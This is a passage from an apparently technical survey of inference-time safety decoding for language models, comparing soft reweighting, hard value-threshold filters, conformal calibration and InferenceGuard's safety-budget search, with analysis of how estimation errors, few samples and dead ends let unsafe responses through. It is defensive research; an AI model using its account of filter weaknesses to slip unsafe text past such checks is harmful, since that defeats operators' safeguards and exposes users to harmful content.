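The value after the last token is the reward, so the constraint at the last step requires an expected reward of at least c from every prefix that is one token short of the end. The model's overall expected reward is an average over those prefixes, so it is also at least c.

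This argument doesn't depend on any of the earlier constraints. If the base model chose the first token in the example without reweighting, and the average rule applied only to the second, the share of safe responses would be 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1, or 58%. Even a model that always opened with "Sure" would end safely half the time. The earlier steps matter because they determine which prefixes the model reaches, and from some prefixes no choice of last token can meet the constraint.

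The proof also relies on padding short responses to full length. Once a response has ended, padding is the only possible token, so the average value equals the reward. A response that ends early and unsafely has a reward of 0, so it breaks the constraint at the next padded step. When responses vary in length, the average rule therefore satisfies the proposition's premise only if every response that ends early is safe.

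### Dead ends that the hard threshold avoids

We now add a fourth opening to the example, "Step", as in "Step 1", and assume that every response that begins this way is unsafe, so its value is 0. We give it a base-model probability of 0.2 and reduce the other three probabilities by a fifth, to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08.

At c = 0.5, the average rule now needs a λ of about 1.77. The openings "Sure", "Well", "No" and "Step" get probabilities of about 0.33, 0.34, 0.23 and 0.10. The average value is then 0.5, so the first step meets the constraint, but about one response in ten begins with "Step". Every option after "Step" has a value of 0, so the average at the second token is 0 for every λ. No λ meets the constraint there, and the premise of Proposition A.2 fails. A hard filter removes "Step" at any threshold above 0.

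At any single prefix, the hard filter and the average rule have almost the same requirement, which is that some token with positive probability has a value of at least c. The average rule needs such a token because no average can exceed the highest value. If the highest value is exactly c and others are lower, the hard filter can still sample that token, but the average rule would need an infinite λ. The two rules also reach different prefixes. After its first token, the hard filter reaches only prefixes that leave it an admissible token. The average rule keeps every token possible, so it can reach any prefix the base model can, including one that already contains the harmful instructions.

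The average constraint limits how often this happens at each step. Values cannot exceed 1, so if they average at least c, tokens of value 0 can have a total probability of at most 1 − c. This limit can be reached. Suppose the base model starts with a doomed token (value 0) 90% of the time and a safe one (value 1) 10% of the time. At c = 0.5, the average rule makes the two equally likely, so half of all responses are doomed from the first token.

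The constraint can fail at one token and still be met at a later one. The earlier openings "The" and "A" both have a value of 0.40, so no λ can raise the average to 0.5 at the first token, but the constraint can be met at the second.

Dead ends after the first token don't break the bound on the overall average if the decoder uses the base model's probabilities wherever no λ works. The weights exp(λV) never fall as the value rises, so the expected reward from any prefix is at least the base model's value, as with the hard filter. If the first constraint can be met, the values after the first token average at least c, so the expected reward at the prompt is also at least c for responses of any length.

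In the example with "Step", 60% of responses end safely, which is above the required 50%. But the average rule does not preserve the safety floor. Under this rule, one response in ten starts with "Step", and the expected reward from that prefix is zero.

### Constraining whole responses

The average constraint can also apply once, to finished responses. The solution multiplies each finished response's probability by exp(λ · reward) and rescales. In the original example, multiplying the probabilities of safe responses by 1.5 and rescaling makes exactly half of responses safe, with a KL divergence of only 0.02. The token-by-token rule overshoots the same target because it imposes a constraint at every prefix.

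*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) had already derived both the soft and hard forms for whole texts. Requiring a 0/1 property to hold in some share of texts typically leads to an exponential weight with a finite λ, while requiring it in every text leads to a filter with no exponential.

Rescaling over all possible responses is infeasible for a real model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instead estimate λ from a small set of prompts with several sampled responses each. They score each response by its helpfulness minus λ times its harm cost, and use binary search to find the λ at which the expected cost meets a budget. Binary search works because the expected cost never rises as λ increases.

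Chittepu and colleagues assume that some model can stay strictly below the budget, and they search only up to a maximum λ because the best value may not be finite. If no λ in that range meets the budget, the search returns the maximum, and the decoder runs with the budget unmet. The budget applies to the average over prompts, so easy prompts can offset a few dangerous ones. For decoders that work token by token, they describe their λ as a heuristic without an exact guarantee.

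One reason is that the exponential of an average differs from the average of an exponential. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best model for whole responses weights each token by the average of exp(λ · reward) over the base model's continuations. Controlled Decoding instead uses exp(λ · average reward). For a 0/1 reward, the correct weight is 1 + (exp(λ) − 1) · V, which is linear in the value V. As λ grows, this weight becomes proportional to V, which gives the closest safe model again.

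With graded rewards, the mismatch can make a decoder choose the wrong branch. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the left branch always earns 0.1, while on the right the base model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise. The average rewards are 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, so with a very large λ, Controlled Decoding always goes left and earns 0.1. A decoder using the correct weights would go right and earn 1.

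The same researchers compared their method with Controlled Decoding on grade-school math problems, using Llama 3 8B. Accuracy was nearly equal, at 78.4% for their method and 77.8% for Controlled Decoding, but their method's KL divergence was 2.65 against 6.39. The formula may not account for all of the difference, since they also trained their value model on text from the reweighted model.

### The case for soft weights

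A decoder with a fixed λ always has a token to sample, so it needs no fallback rule. When the tokens' values are equal, it leaves their probabilities unchanged. At the choice between "The" and "A", where the hard filter has a dead end, Controlled Decoding keeps both probabilities at 0.5 and first changes the probabilities at the second token. With λ = 1.21, the response is then safe 69% of the time, up from 40%.

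Soft weights also preserve good responses that begin badly, such as safe ones that open with "Sure". This may be a good reason to prefer reweighting for an operator who mainly wants to shift a model's tone or make mildly bad answers rarer.

This reason is weaker when a single bad response can do serious harm, because unsafe tokens also stay possible. λ would have to be about 6 to make the safe token after "Sure" 99% likely, and one response in a hundred from that prefix would still be unsafe, while no value of λ helps after "Step".

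## The same filter with learned values, few samples and several thresholds

With exact values, a hard filter keeps every finished response safe unless the prompt itself is a dead end. Einbinder and colleagues instead estimate the values with a small classifier, and their program checks at most a few dozen candidates for each next token. Either shortcut can leave the program without an acceptable token in the middle of a response. Adding a second threshold can also cause this, even when all the values are exact.

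### How the program chooses a token

Before a language model computes probabilities for the next token, it turns the prefix into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The classifier, called a probe, takes this list as input. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open model, the list has 4,096 entries, and the probe is a three-layer neural network that outputs one value estimate.

To train the probe, the researchers sampled 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge described earlier, labeled each finished response safe or unsafe. The probe learned to predict the label from every position in the response. Each label reflects only one continuation, but over many responses the predictions should approach the value.

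For each token of a response, the program draws up to K candidates from the base model and takes the first whose value estimate is at least c. The experiments mostly use K = 40. If all K candidates fail, the program falls back on the one with the highest estimate. A fallback can therefore happen at a true dead end or just because the draws missed the admissible tokens.

The training method distorts the estimates predictably. Unsafe responses are rare, so the researchers gave them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3, and used a loss function that gives less weight to easy cases. If we ignore an extra term that discourages jumps in the estimates between neighboring tokens, a probe that minimized this loss perfectly would estimate 0.5 for a prefix with a true value of 0.7, and about 0.15 for one with a true value of 0.1.

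This distortion does no harm by itself, because it leaves the order of the values unchanged. A threshold of 0.5 on the distorted estimates would remove the same tokens as a threshold of 0.7 on the true values. The harmful errors change the order, so that a worse token passes and a better one fails.

### What calibration guarantees

A threshold on a distorted scale is hard for an operator to interpret. Einbinder and colleagues therefore let the operator choose α, the largest share of safe responses that the filter may disturb, and then use conformal calibration to find the threshold.

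The researchers took 1,000 held-out examples and kept only the safe responses, 79% to 86% of the total depending on the dataset. For each response, they recorded the lowest estimate at any token. A filter with threshold c would have interrupted the response exactly when this minimum was below c.

Suppose there are 860 safe responses and α is 5%. The procedure sets c to the 43rd lowest of their minimums. If a new safe response comes from the same source, its minimum is equally likely to take any of the 861 possible ranks. The filter interrupts the response only if its minimum is among the lowest 43, which has a probability of 43/861, or just under 5%.

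This bound holds regardless of the probe's quality. It follows from a theorem in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) for losses that move in only one direction as the setting changes. The loss here is 1 if the filter interrupts a safe response and 0 if it doesn't, and raising c can only change a 0 to a 1. In the experiments, the share of safe responses that the filter interrupted stayed close to α over the whole range of α values.

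The guarantee is an average over prompts and over possible calibration sets, so the filter may disturb far more than 5% of the safe answers to some kinds of prompt. It also doesn't ensure that the filter stops any unsafe responses. For example, if a useless probe gave every prefix an estimate of 0.5, calibration would set c to 0.5 and every token would pass, so the filter would leave safe and unsafe responses alike unchanged.

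The probe that the researchers released for Mistral shows the same problem in practice. The documentation of the *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)* gives a conformal threshold of about 0.80, at which the filter "barely intervenes" and the unsafe rate is about the same as without it. The probe estimates the chance of an *unsafe* ending, so 0.80 corresponds to a value of only 0.2. The recommended threshold of 0.3, which corresponds to a value of 0.7, reduced the unsafe rate from 46.2% to 35.9% on 2,178 unseen prompts with K = 8.

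In robotics, *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) calibrates in the other direction. It sets the threshold from the scores of known unsafe actions, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. A text filter could similarly use unsafe responses to choose c so that it interrupts, say, 95% of them. But the program then has to write a replacement, and calibration on the base model's responses doesn't bound how often the replacement is unsafe.

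A more direct method would be to run the filter at several thresholds, measure the share of unsafe responses at each, and choose c from those results. The standard theorem requires the loss to be monotone, but when the values are estimates, a higher threshold does not always make responses safer, because it can force more fallbacks or remove a good token that the probe scores too low. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof needs monotonicity only to establish a kind of stability in the calibration procedure. A safety guarantee may therefore be possible, but it would require proving stability for this filter without monotonicity.

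### How errors create dead ends

Suppose every estimate is within η of the true value. If c is 0.5 and η is 0.1, a token that passes may have a true value as low as 0.4.

Finished responses can still all be safe. After the last token, the true value is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The estimate for an unsafe response is therefore at most η, and the filter rejects it if η is below c. If c is 0.5, even an error of 0.4 lets no unsafe response through, as long as no fallback occurs.

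However, the argument that ruled out dead ends after the first token no longer works. Here is what remains of it:

1. The prefix has passed the filter, so its estimate is at least c and its true value is at least c − η.
2. True values average out, so some next token also has a true value of at least c − η.
3. The estimate for that token can be another η too low, so it may be only c − 2η.

For example, suppose c is 0.5 and η is 0.1. A prefix with a true value of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.5 passes. If every possible next token also has a true value of 0.4 but an estimate of 0.3, none passes, and the program reaches a dead end even though the response is no more dangerous than it was one token earlier.

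The operator can limit dead ends by keeping the true values of prefixes well above the threshold c. If a prefix has a true value of at least c + η, some next token does too, and that token's estimate is at least c, so the filter allows it. Dead ends can therefore occur only where the true value is below c + η.

At a dead end the program takes the token with the highest estimate. Assume for now that it can compare every token in the vocabulary. The best token has a true value at least as high as the prefix's, but its estimate may be η too low, while a worse token's estimate may be η too high. The program may then choose the worse token and lose up to 2η of true value.

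If this happens at every step of a 500-token response, the total loss can reach 1,000η. A starting value of 0.5 could then fall to zero unless η is below 0.0005. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a similar bound for a controller that always picks the action with the best estimated value. If the controller has an exact model of its surroundings, the loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ), where ε is the error in the values and γ is a discount on future rewards. For γ = 0.998, which corresponds to looking about 500 steps ahead, the bound is 998ε.

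This is a worst case, and real errors are unlikely to favor a worse token 500 times in a row. Errors also build up only over an unbroken run of fallbacks, because a token that passes the filter has a true value of at least c − η no matter how many fallbacks came before it.

Still, there are two reasons to expect errors to be worse than random. The fallback takes the highest of up to 40 estimates, so it tends to select tokens whose values are overestimated. The filter also leads to prefixes that the base model seldom writes, and few of those appear in the probe's training data. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the inaccuracy of value functions to this gap between the text they are trained on and the text they have to judge, and addresses it by refining the value function in several rounds.

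### Why a hard threshold can resist small errors

Small errors in the values cause more trouble for decoders that reweight tokens. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies the decoder that multiplies each token's probability by its value, which gives the closest safe model when the values are exact. In one example, the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and any text that contains c is invalid. The value estimates are exact except after each a, where they are slightly too high.

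Suppose the learned values for a are 10% too high. The decoder then writes a about 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters, that gives about 524 a's instead of the expected 500, while chance alone would typically move the count by about 16. The text stays valid because it never contains a c, but its distribution drifts further from the correct one as it gets longer. A hard filter with a threshold close enough to zero would remove c and leave a and b equally likely, because the error doesn't move either letter across the threshold.

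Einbinder and colleagues make the same comparison for a single token. Only tokens with true values within η of the threshold can change sides, so if there are none, the error has no effect on the filter. If a token does change sides, the effect can be large. In our running example, where "Sure", "Well" and "No" have values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1, an η of 0.05 changes nothing at c = 0.5. But an η of 0.15 could push "Well" below the threshold. The filter would then always open with "No", which moves 75 percentage points of probability. The average rule with λ = 1.21 would move at most about 9 points.

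Some errors do much more harm than their size suggests. Rohatgi and colleagues also consider an estimate that is always one token late, so that each candidate gets the value of the prefix before it. In the running example, "Sure", "Well" and "No" would then all have an estimate of 0.40, so all three pass at c = 0.3. After "Sure", both possible endings have an estimate of 0.2, so neither passes, and the fallback does not favor the safe one. After "Well" and "No", every candidate passes. The filtered model therefore ends safely 40% of the time, as often as the base model.

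The late estimate still contains useful information, because it shows that the *previous* token was a bad choice. Rohatgi and colleagues make use of this with an algorithm called VGB, which can erase tokens. Each move either adds a token, with a weight equal to its base-model probability times its estimate, or erases the last one, with a weight equal to the current prefix's estimate. With the late estimates, VGB would erase "Sure" with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, but "No" with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 1), or 29%. (Half the time it makes no move at all, which the proof requires.)

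If VGB has the exact reward for finished responses, and its estimates elsewhere are within a constant factor of the true values, the distribution of its finished responses can be made as close to the correct one as the operator wants. This takes extra time because the number of moves grows roughly with the square of the response's length, and a run may stop partway through a response and have to start again. Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on tasks such as balanced brackets and Python test cases, where it generally matched the correct distribution better than decoders that only move forward.

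They also show that no efficient algorithm can reproduce the correct distribution if the only guarantee is a bound on the absolute error, like our η. With an absolute error of 0.01, a prefix that has a 1% chance of a safe ending can get the same learned value as one that has none. This matters less for a filter that only has to avoid unsafe endings, because it can reject both prefixes.

Another of their results suggests how a better probe could prevent dead ends. They call an estimate consistent if it is the exact value for some other reward. Such an estimate may be wrong about safety, but it still equals the average of the estimates one token later, so our earlier argument applies. However wrong the estimate is, the filter has no dead ends after the first token, and every finished response scores at least c on the reward the estimate actually measures.

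An ordinary probe need not be consistent, because training fits each position separately. Einbinder and colleagues penalize differences between neighboring estimates, but that is a different requirement. Consistency allows large jumps as long as they cancel on average, and a good probe has to jump when the model writes a decisive word.

### What few samples change

The program draws at most K candidates, so it can miss admissible tokens that exist. With exact values, the accepted mass Z at a prefix of value V is at least (V − c)/(1 − c), as shown earlier. All K independent draws fail with probability (1 − Z)^K. For c = 0.5 and K = 40, the worst cases are:

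| Value of the prefix | Smallest possible Z | Chance that all 40 draws fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.0001 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.45 |

The number of draws needed rises sharply near the threshold. At a value of 0.51, the program would need about 456 draws to reduce the chance of failure to 0.0001. A small chance of failure at each token also adds up over a long response. If the value stayed at 0.6 and Z at 0.20 for 500 tokens, about 6% of responses would need at least one fallback.

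If the program draws no admissible token, the safety floor no longer holds, and an unsafe response can get through at the last token. But with exact values, the filter is still no worse than no filter, because the token the program takes never has a lower value than the first one it drew, which is what the base model would have written. If the first draw passes, the program keeps it. If it fails, the program takes either a token that passes, which has a higher value, or the best of all the candidates, which has a value at least as high.

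The filtered model's expected reward is at least the base model's for any K and any threshold, including at true dead ends. We don't need to assume that Z is positive. The proof works backwards from the end of the response, like the proof of Theorem 3.2.

If the value estimates are off by at most η, the final choice's true value is at most 2η below the first draw's, because its estimate is at least as high. Tokens that the filter leaves alone cause no loss, so the expected reward can fall below the base model's by at most 2η times the average number of tokens replaced per response. This is a reason to intervene rarely, even if the operator doesn't mind changing the model's style.

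### Two thresholds can contradict each other

Operators often want a response to have more than one property. Einbinder and colleagues suggest extending the filter either by combining the rewards into one score or by giving each objective its own threshold. Separate thresholds can cause dead ends even with exact values and unlimited draws.

Suppose a response should be both harmless and helpful, and the threshold for each is 0.5. At some prefix the base model is equally likely to start refusing or complying:

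| | Chance of harmless | Chance of helpful | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 0.1 |
| After a refusing token | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 |
| After a complying token | 0.1 | 0.9 | at most 0.1 |

The prefix meets both thresholds. By the averaging argument, each threshold therefore has a next token that meets it, but the two tokens are different and neither meets both.

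The remedy is to define one reward that is 1 only if the finished response is both harmless and helpful. The last column of the table shows its value, the joint value. Like any other value, a prefix's joint value is the probability-weighted average of the values after each possible next token. With a threshold of 0.5 on the joint value, the filter would have rejected the prefix earlier. If the joint value is exactly 0.1 in every row, a threshold of 0.05 would let both tokens through and, with exact values, still make every finished response harmless and helpful.

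Taking the lower of the two separate values doesn't work, because that minimum can fall whichever token comes next. Here it drops from 0.5 at the prefix to 0.1 after either token.

An operator who already has two separate values can add them and subtract 1. The chance that both properties hold is never less than the result, and the result's average over the next token equals its current value. Filtering on this result with a threshold above zero rules out dead ends after the first token and accepts only complete responses with both properties. The method is cautious and would never allow the prefix in the table, where the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the values come from two probes with errors of η each, the result can be off by up to 2η.

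Calibration is easier to extend to several objectives. If each of two thresholds interrupts at most 2.5% of the responses that are good in every respect, together they interrupt at most 5%. Einbinder and colleagues propose splitting α this way, but the split limits only these interruptions and doesn't ensure that any token meets both thresholds.

### How well the filter works in tests

Einbinder and colleagues used three small open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-4-E4B) and the same three collections of prompts as before. The next table gives results for two of the collections with K = 40. Without the filter, the safety rates were 84% on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails.

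| α | Safe, HH-RLHF | Safe, BeaverTails | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 86.5% | 83% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 85.5% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 90.0% | 44% | 48% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 92.5% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 13% | 15% |

At α = 0.05, where the calibration guarantee is strongest, the filter has no measurable effect on safety. Safety clearly improves only at settings that allow the filter to disturb nearly half or more of the safe responses. The standard errors for the safety figures are about two percentage points, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

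This trade-off would not exist with exact values, so the table shows how much the operator loses by using a probe and a limited number of draws.

The other decoders in the comparison, Controlled Decoding, CARDS and ARGS, changed every response. The filter's responses stayed much closer to the base model's at the same level of safety. But on PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

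On HH-RLHF, the share of helpful responses fell from 50% at α = 0.05 to 42% at α = 0.85. The helpfulness judge is instructed to count a refusal as unhelpful even if the user asked for help with a crime, so some of the decline is an intended effect of the filter.

The same judge labeled the probe's training data and scored the responses for safety, so the probe may have learned this judge's biases along with real signs of harm. An independent judge could find a smaller improvement in safety.

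#### How accurate the probe is

The researchers measured expected calibration error, which groups similar estimates together and compares the average estimate in each group with the share of responses that were safe. Depending on the position in the response, the error was 0.127 to 0.157 on HH-RLHF, 0.169 to 0.182 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 0.163 to 0.204 on BeaverTails.

These averages are hundreds of times larger than 0.0005, the limit for 500 fallbacks in a row, and the largest single error must be larger still. But part of the error probably comes from the weighted training loss, which shifts the scale without changing which tokens a suitable threshold removes. The probe is better at ranking responses. On HH-RLHF, it scored a randomly chosen safe response as safer than a randomly chosen unsafe one about 95% of the time.

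The probe's mistakes near the end of a response are more worrying, because the filter depends on its last check. At a cutoff of 0.5, the probe's average score over the last quarter of a response missed 31% of the unsafe responses on HH-RLHF, 24% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 41% on BeaverTails. An operator could have the judge check the finished response and catch the unsafe endings it recognizes. But if every available ending were unsafe, the program would have to start again or refuse.

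A probe that classifies well can still filter poorly. According to the documentation of the *value-steer* probe, a model's hidden states differ slightly between reading a whole response at once and writing it token by token. A probe trained on the states from reading can therefore fail to steer the model.

#### The noise test

To test robustness, the researchers added random noise to the estimates at each step. They varied the noise's standard deviation from zero to twice the natural variation of the estimates within a response. The filter produced a larger share of safe responses than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 settings.

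| | No noise | Noise equal to natural variation | Twice that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Controlled Decoding | 90.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5% | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Controlled Decoding | 79.5% | 82.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5% | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| BeaverTails, Controlled Decoding | 88.5% | 90.0% | 87.0% |

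This is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems from the count of 14, because the filter was already ahead on all three collections before the researchers added noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter dropped 8.5 points under noise equal to the natural variation, while Controlled Decoding didn't decline.

Noise could also do little harm to Controlled Decoding. The researchers set its λ to 0.2, the lowest setting they tried elsewhere, so that both methods would meet a similar constraint. That λ raises the odds of a perfectly safe token, relative to one that is certain to end badly, by a factor of only about 1.22. Random noise is also a mild test because it partly cancels over a response, whereas a probe that is wrong about a certain kind of request will repeatedly make the same error.

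#### How often the fallback occurs

Einbinder and colleagues varied K from 10 to 80 and recorded a fallback rate for each setting. The standard errors match a yes-or-no count over 200 responses, so the rate appears to be the share of responses with at least one fallback, not the share of tokens. The rate was at most 10% except on HH-RLHF at α = 0.85, where it was 70.0% for K = 10, 69.5% for K = 20, 68.0% for K = 40 and 71.5% for K = 80.

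If bad luck were the cause, more draws should make failures rarer. If each of these responses had one difficult position with 5% of the probability on admissible tokens, all the draws would fail 60% of the time with K = 10, 13% with K = 40 and less than 2% with K = 80. The measured rate didn't fall at all. For all 80 draws to fail nine times out of ten at a single position, the probability on admissible tokens, Z, must be below about 0.13%.

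A somewhat larger Z could also produce a flat rate if each response had hundreds of difficult positions, because the program could fail at any of them. In either case, the filter accepts almost nothing at many positions, and increasing K from 10 to 80 does not fix this.

Errors in the probe may not be the cause. At α = 0.85, calibration sets the threshold so high that about 85% of the base model's safe responses fall below it at some point. Even with exact values, a threshold above the prompt's value can leave no admissible first token, as in the example of a model that opens with "The" or "A". A risky prompt may cause the same problem for the program.

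The fallbacks did not make the responses noticeably less safe. At α = 0.85 and K = 40, 96% of HH-RLHF responses were safe even though 68% of them contained a fallback. The best of 40 candidates is often a reasonable token even if it misses a very high threshold. However, the safety of responses containing a fallback depends on the fallback, and the floor at c does not guarantee it.

Einbinder and colleagues do not recommend this setting, because such a high α only weakly protects the base model's behavior. It is also slower, and with K = 40 the program wrote about 45 tokens per second on HH-RLHF, compared with 69 at α = 0.05.

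#### Safe responses that became unsafe

The researchers publish examples of success and failure. In one success, a user asks for tips for an aspiring jewel thief. The base model starts advising the user on how to plan a heist, while the filtered model turns to jewelry appraisal.

In three other examples, the base model's response was safe and the filtered model's was not. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested safer projects. With α = 0.25, the filtered model opened the same way but then described a Molotov cocktail "for educational purposes". The filtered model also began to explain how people build a crack pipe (α = 0.05) and listed tactics for emotional manipulation (α = 0.25). In both of these cases, the base model had continued with a warning.

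If no fallback occurred at the end of these responses, the probe must have estimated each finished response's value at c or more, even though the true value was zero.

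## InferenceGuard: carrying a safety budget along with the text

Soft weights reduce average harm but leave every harmful response possible. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) introduce InferenceGuard in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. It aims to keep every response below a fixed limit on harm without changing the base model's weights. Each response starts with a safety budget. As the response grows, a cost model, trained separately to score harm, scores the unsafe text, and InferenceGuard subtracts those scores from the remaining budget.

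### From a constraint to a penalty

There are two kinds of cost. The task cost, T, measures how unhelpful the response is, and it arrives only with the last token. The safety cost, C, can arrive at any token, so that unsafe text shows up early. The constrained problem is to find the rule for choosing tokens that solves

minimize E[Σₜ γᵗ · T(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ · C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the prefix at step t, aₜ is the next token and d is the budget. The discount γ makes later costs count slightly less. In the experiments d is 10 and γ is 0.999, so a cost 128 tokens into the response counts about 88% as much as the same cost at the start.

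This constraint limits only the average, so individual responses can still go far over budget. Ji and colleagues therefore replace it with a stricter one that requires the total to be at most d in every response the model can produce.

To enforce the stricter constraint, they add the remaining budget, z, to the state. It starts at z₀ = d, and each token updates it:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − C(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ

Dividing by γ has the same effect as discounting later costs, because it makes the remaining budget go slightly further at each step. The constraint then becomes part of the objective:

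new cost at step t = T(sₜ, aₜ) if zₜ > 0, and ∞ if zₜ ≤ 0

Only one expected sum is left to minimize, and overspending makes it infinite. In practice the program uses a large number n instead of infinity. (A response that spends exactly the whole budget meets the original limit but counts as overspent here. This is harmless for safety, though it could exclude the best response.)

The method comes from reinforcement learning. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for tasks such as landing a plane, where the probability of failure should be zero. "Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".

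### Why past spending matters

Suppose a user asks for a three-sentence battle scene, and the safety budget is 4 with no discount (γ = 1). The first and third sentences can each be violent, with a cost of 2, or calm, with a cost of 0. The second sentence has a cost of 1 regardless of the first.

| Opening | Budget after sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | After a violent ending | After a calm ending |
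|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Calm | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The violent ending adds the same amount to the total in both rows, but the total stays within the budget only after the calm opening. A cap of 2 on each sentence would allow both versions, including the one that totals 5.

A language model's prefix still contains the opening, so a program that knows the budget could work out how much has been used by scoring the text again. Tracking the budget is still useful because a classifier that reads the base model's hidden states may not be able to recover scores that a different model assigned. Sootla and colleagues point out that tracking also lets one policy work with several budgets. For a robot, tracking can be essential. If the state is just the robot's position, two routes that use different amounts of the budget can end in the same state.

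However, the tracker records only the past, so it can't prevent dead ends by itself. Suppose that after the violent opening, every possible third sentence uses at least 2 units of the budget. The first two sentences pass because some budget is left, but then no third sentence fits. The argument that rules out such dead ends for exact values doesn't apply here, because the remaining budget isn't an average over possible continuations.

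Ji and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered adding the tracker to two token-by-token decoders, ARGS and RE-Control. The budget did not affect the choice of tokens until it ran out, and by then the decoder could not recover.

### What the theorem guarantees

By Theorem 2 of the paper, if the problem with the infinite penalty has an optimal policy with a finite expected cost, that policy stays within the budget almost surely (with probability one). This is because a response that exceeds the budget has infinite cost, so giving it any positive probability would make the expected cost infinite.

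The finite expected cost is a feasibility condition. At least one possible response has to fit the budget, or every policy has an infinite cost and the theorem doesn't apply. This condition is probably mild for text, since a short refusal should have a very low cost.

A bigger limitation is that "safe" means only that the cost model's total is within the budget. If the cost model gives a harmful sentence a cost of zero, the theorem does not rule it out. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) provides strict guarantees when the safety dynamics, meaning how actions lead to unsafe situations, are known. In text, the effect of an action is easy to know because each action just adds a token, but it is uncertain whether the cost model recognizes harm.

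The program uses a finite penalty in place of the theorem's infinite one. Ji and colleagues prove that the optimal cost under the finite penalty approaches the optimal cost under the infinite one as n grows. For text of limited length, one can show more directly that a large enough n suffices. Since the chosen token is always the one added, the best policy can always write a response with the lowest possible cost. If every response within the safety budget has a cost of at most 10, and the penalty raises the cost of every response over the budget above 10, the response with the lowest cost must be within the budget.

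The guarantee is much stronger than a safety floor such as 0.5, which allows half of the responses from a prefix to be unsafe. If the reward is 1 for staying within the budget and 0 otherwise, the theorem gives a floor of 1. A value filter with exact values for this reward would achieve the same floor, except on prompts where it has a dead end.

The optimal policy avoids those dead ends because it needs only one continuation that stays within the safety budget, even if the base model would rarely choose it. In the earlier example where a threshold of 0.5 rejected both "The" and "A", the optimal policy would pick one of them and then write the safe second token.

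The optimal policy is hard to find. Even with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10⁵¹² possible responses of 128 tokens, so InferenceGuard searches a small sample of them.

### How the search works

Beam search extends many partial responses, called beams, in parallel and regularly drops the worst. In the main experiments, InferenceGuard samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens each from the base model, scores them and keeps the best 32. It then extends those in the same way until, after four rounds, the responses reach the maximum length of 128 tokens.

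If the cost model can score unfinished text, the program updates each beam's budget. It uses task cost to rank the beams that still have budget and gives the others the penalty n.

A beam can have budget left and still run out before the response ends, so Ji and colleagues also train a critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters that takes the base model's hidden states and the remaining budget as input. It estimates the probability that some budget will be left at the end, and separately predicts the final task cost. They train it on five base-model responses to each training prompt. A beam whose estimated probability is 0.5 or lower gets the penalty n.

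The critic is in effect a value filter with a threshold of 0.5, applied to blocks of 32 tokens. It also has the mismatch described earlier, because it predicts how the base model would finish the response, while the search will keep choosing the best blocks. If the base model rarely stays within the budget on some prompt, the critic may reject every opening block, including some that the search could have completed safely.

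### When no beam is safe

If every beam gets the penalty, the program samples again and blocks each token that a failed beam had at the same position, so the new beams have to be different. With 128 failed beams, this can remove most of the likely tokens at a position. It could also remove the usual first word of a refusal, if a failed beam began with it.

The experiments allow two attempts per round. After the second, the program keeps the new beams even if all of them failed. It has no basis for choosing among them, because each has the same score, n. (The published pseudocode accepts a round if some score is above zero. A large positive penalty would always pass that test, so the signs there must differ from those in the main text.)

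A beam that failed only because of the critic's estimate may still end within the budget. If costs are never negative, a beam that has already overspent will end over budget, but the program may still return it as the answer.

The theorem doesn't cover this branch, because it describes the optimal policy and Ji and colleagues do not prove that their search finds that policy. There may well be a response within the safety budget that the program never samples.

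*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives a more modest guarantee that makes this condition explicit. Its method samples N finished responses and picks the one with the highest score, defined as the reward minus λ times any excess over the budget. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 10 and λ is 100. A response within the budget then scores at least 0, while one that exceeds it by more than 0.1 scores below 10 − 100 × 0.1 = 0. The chosen response therefore exceeds the budget by at most 0.1, provided that at least one of the N samples was within it. If none was, the guarantee no longer holds, but the score still penalizes larger excesses more.

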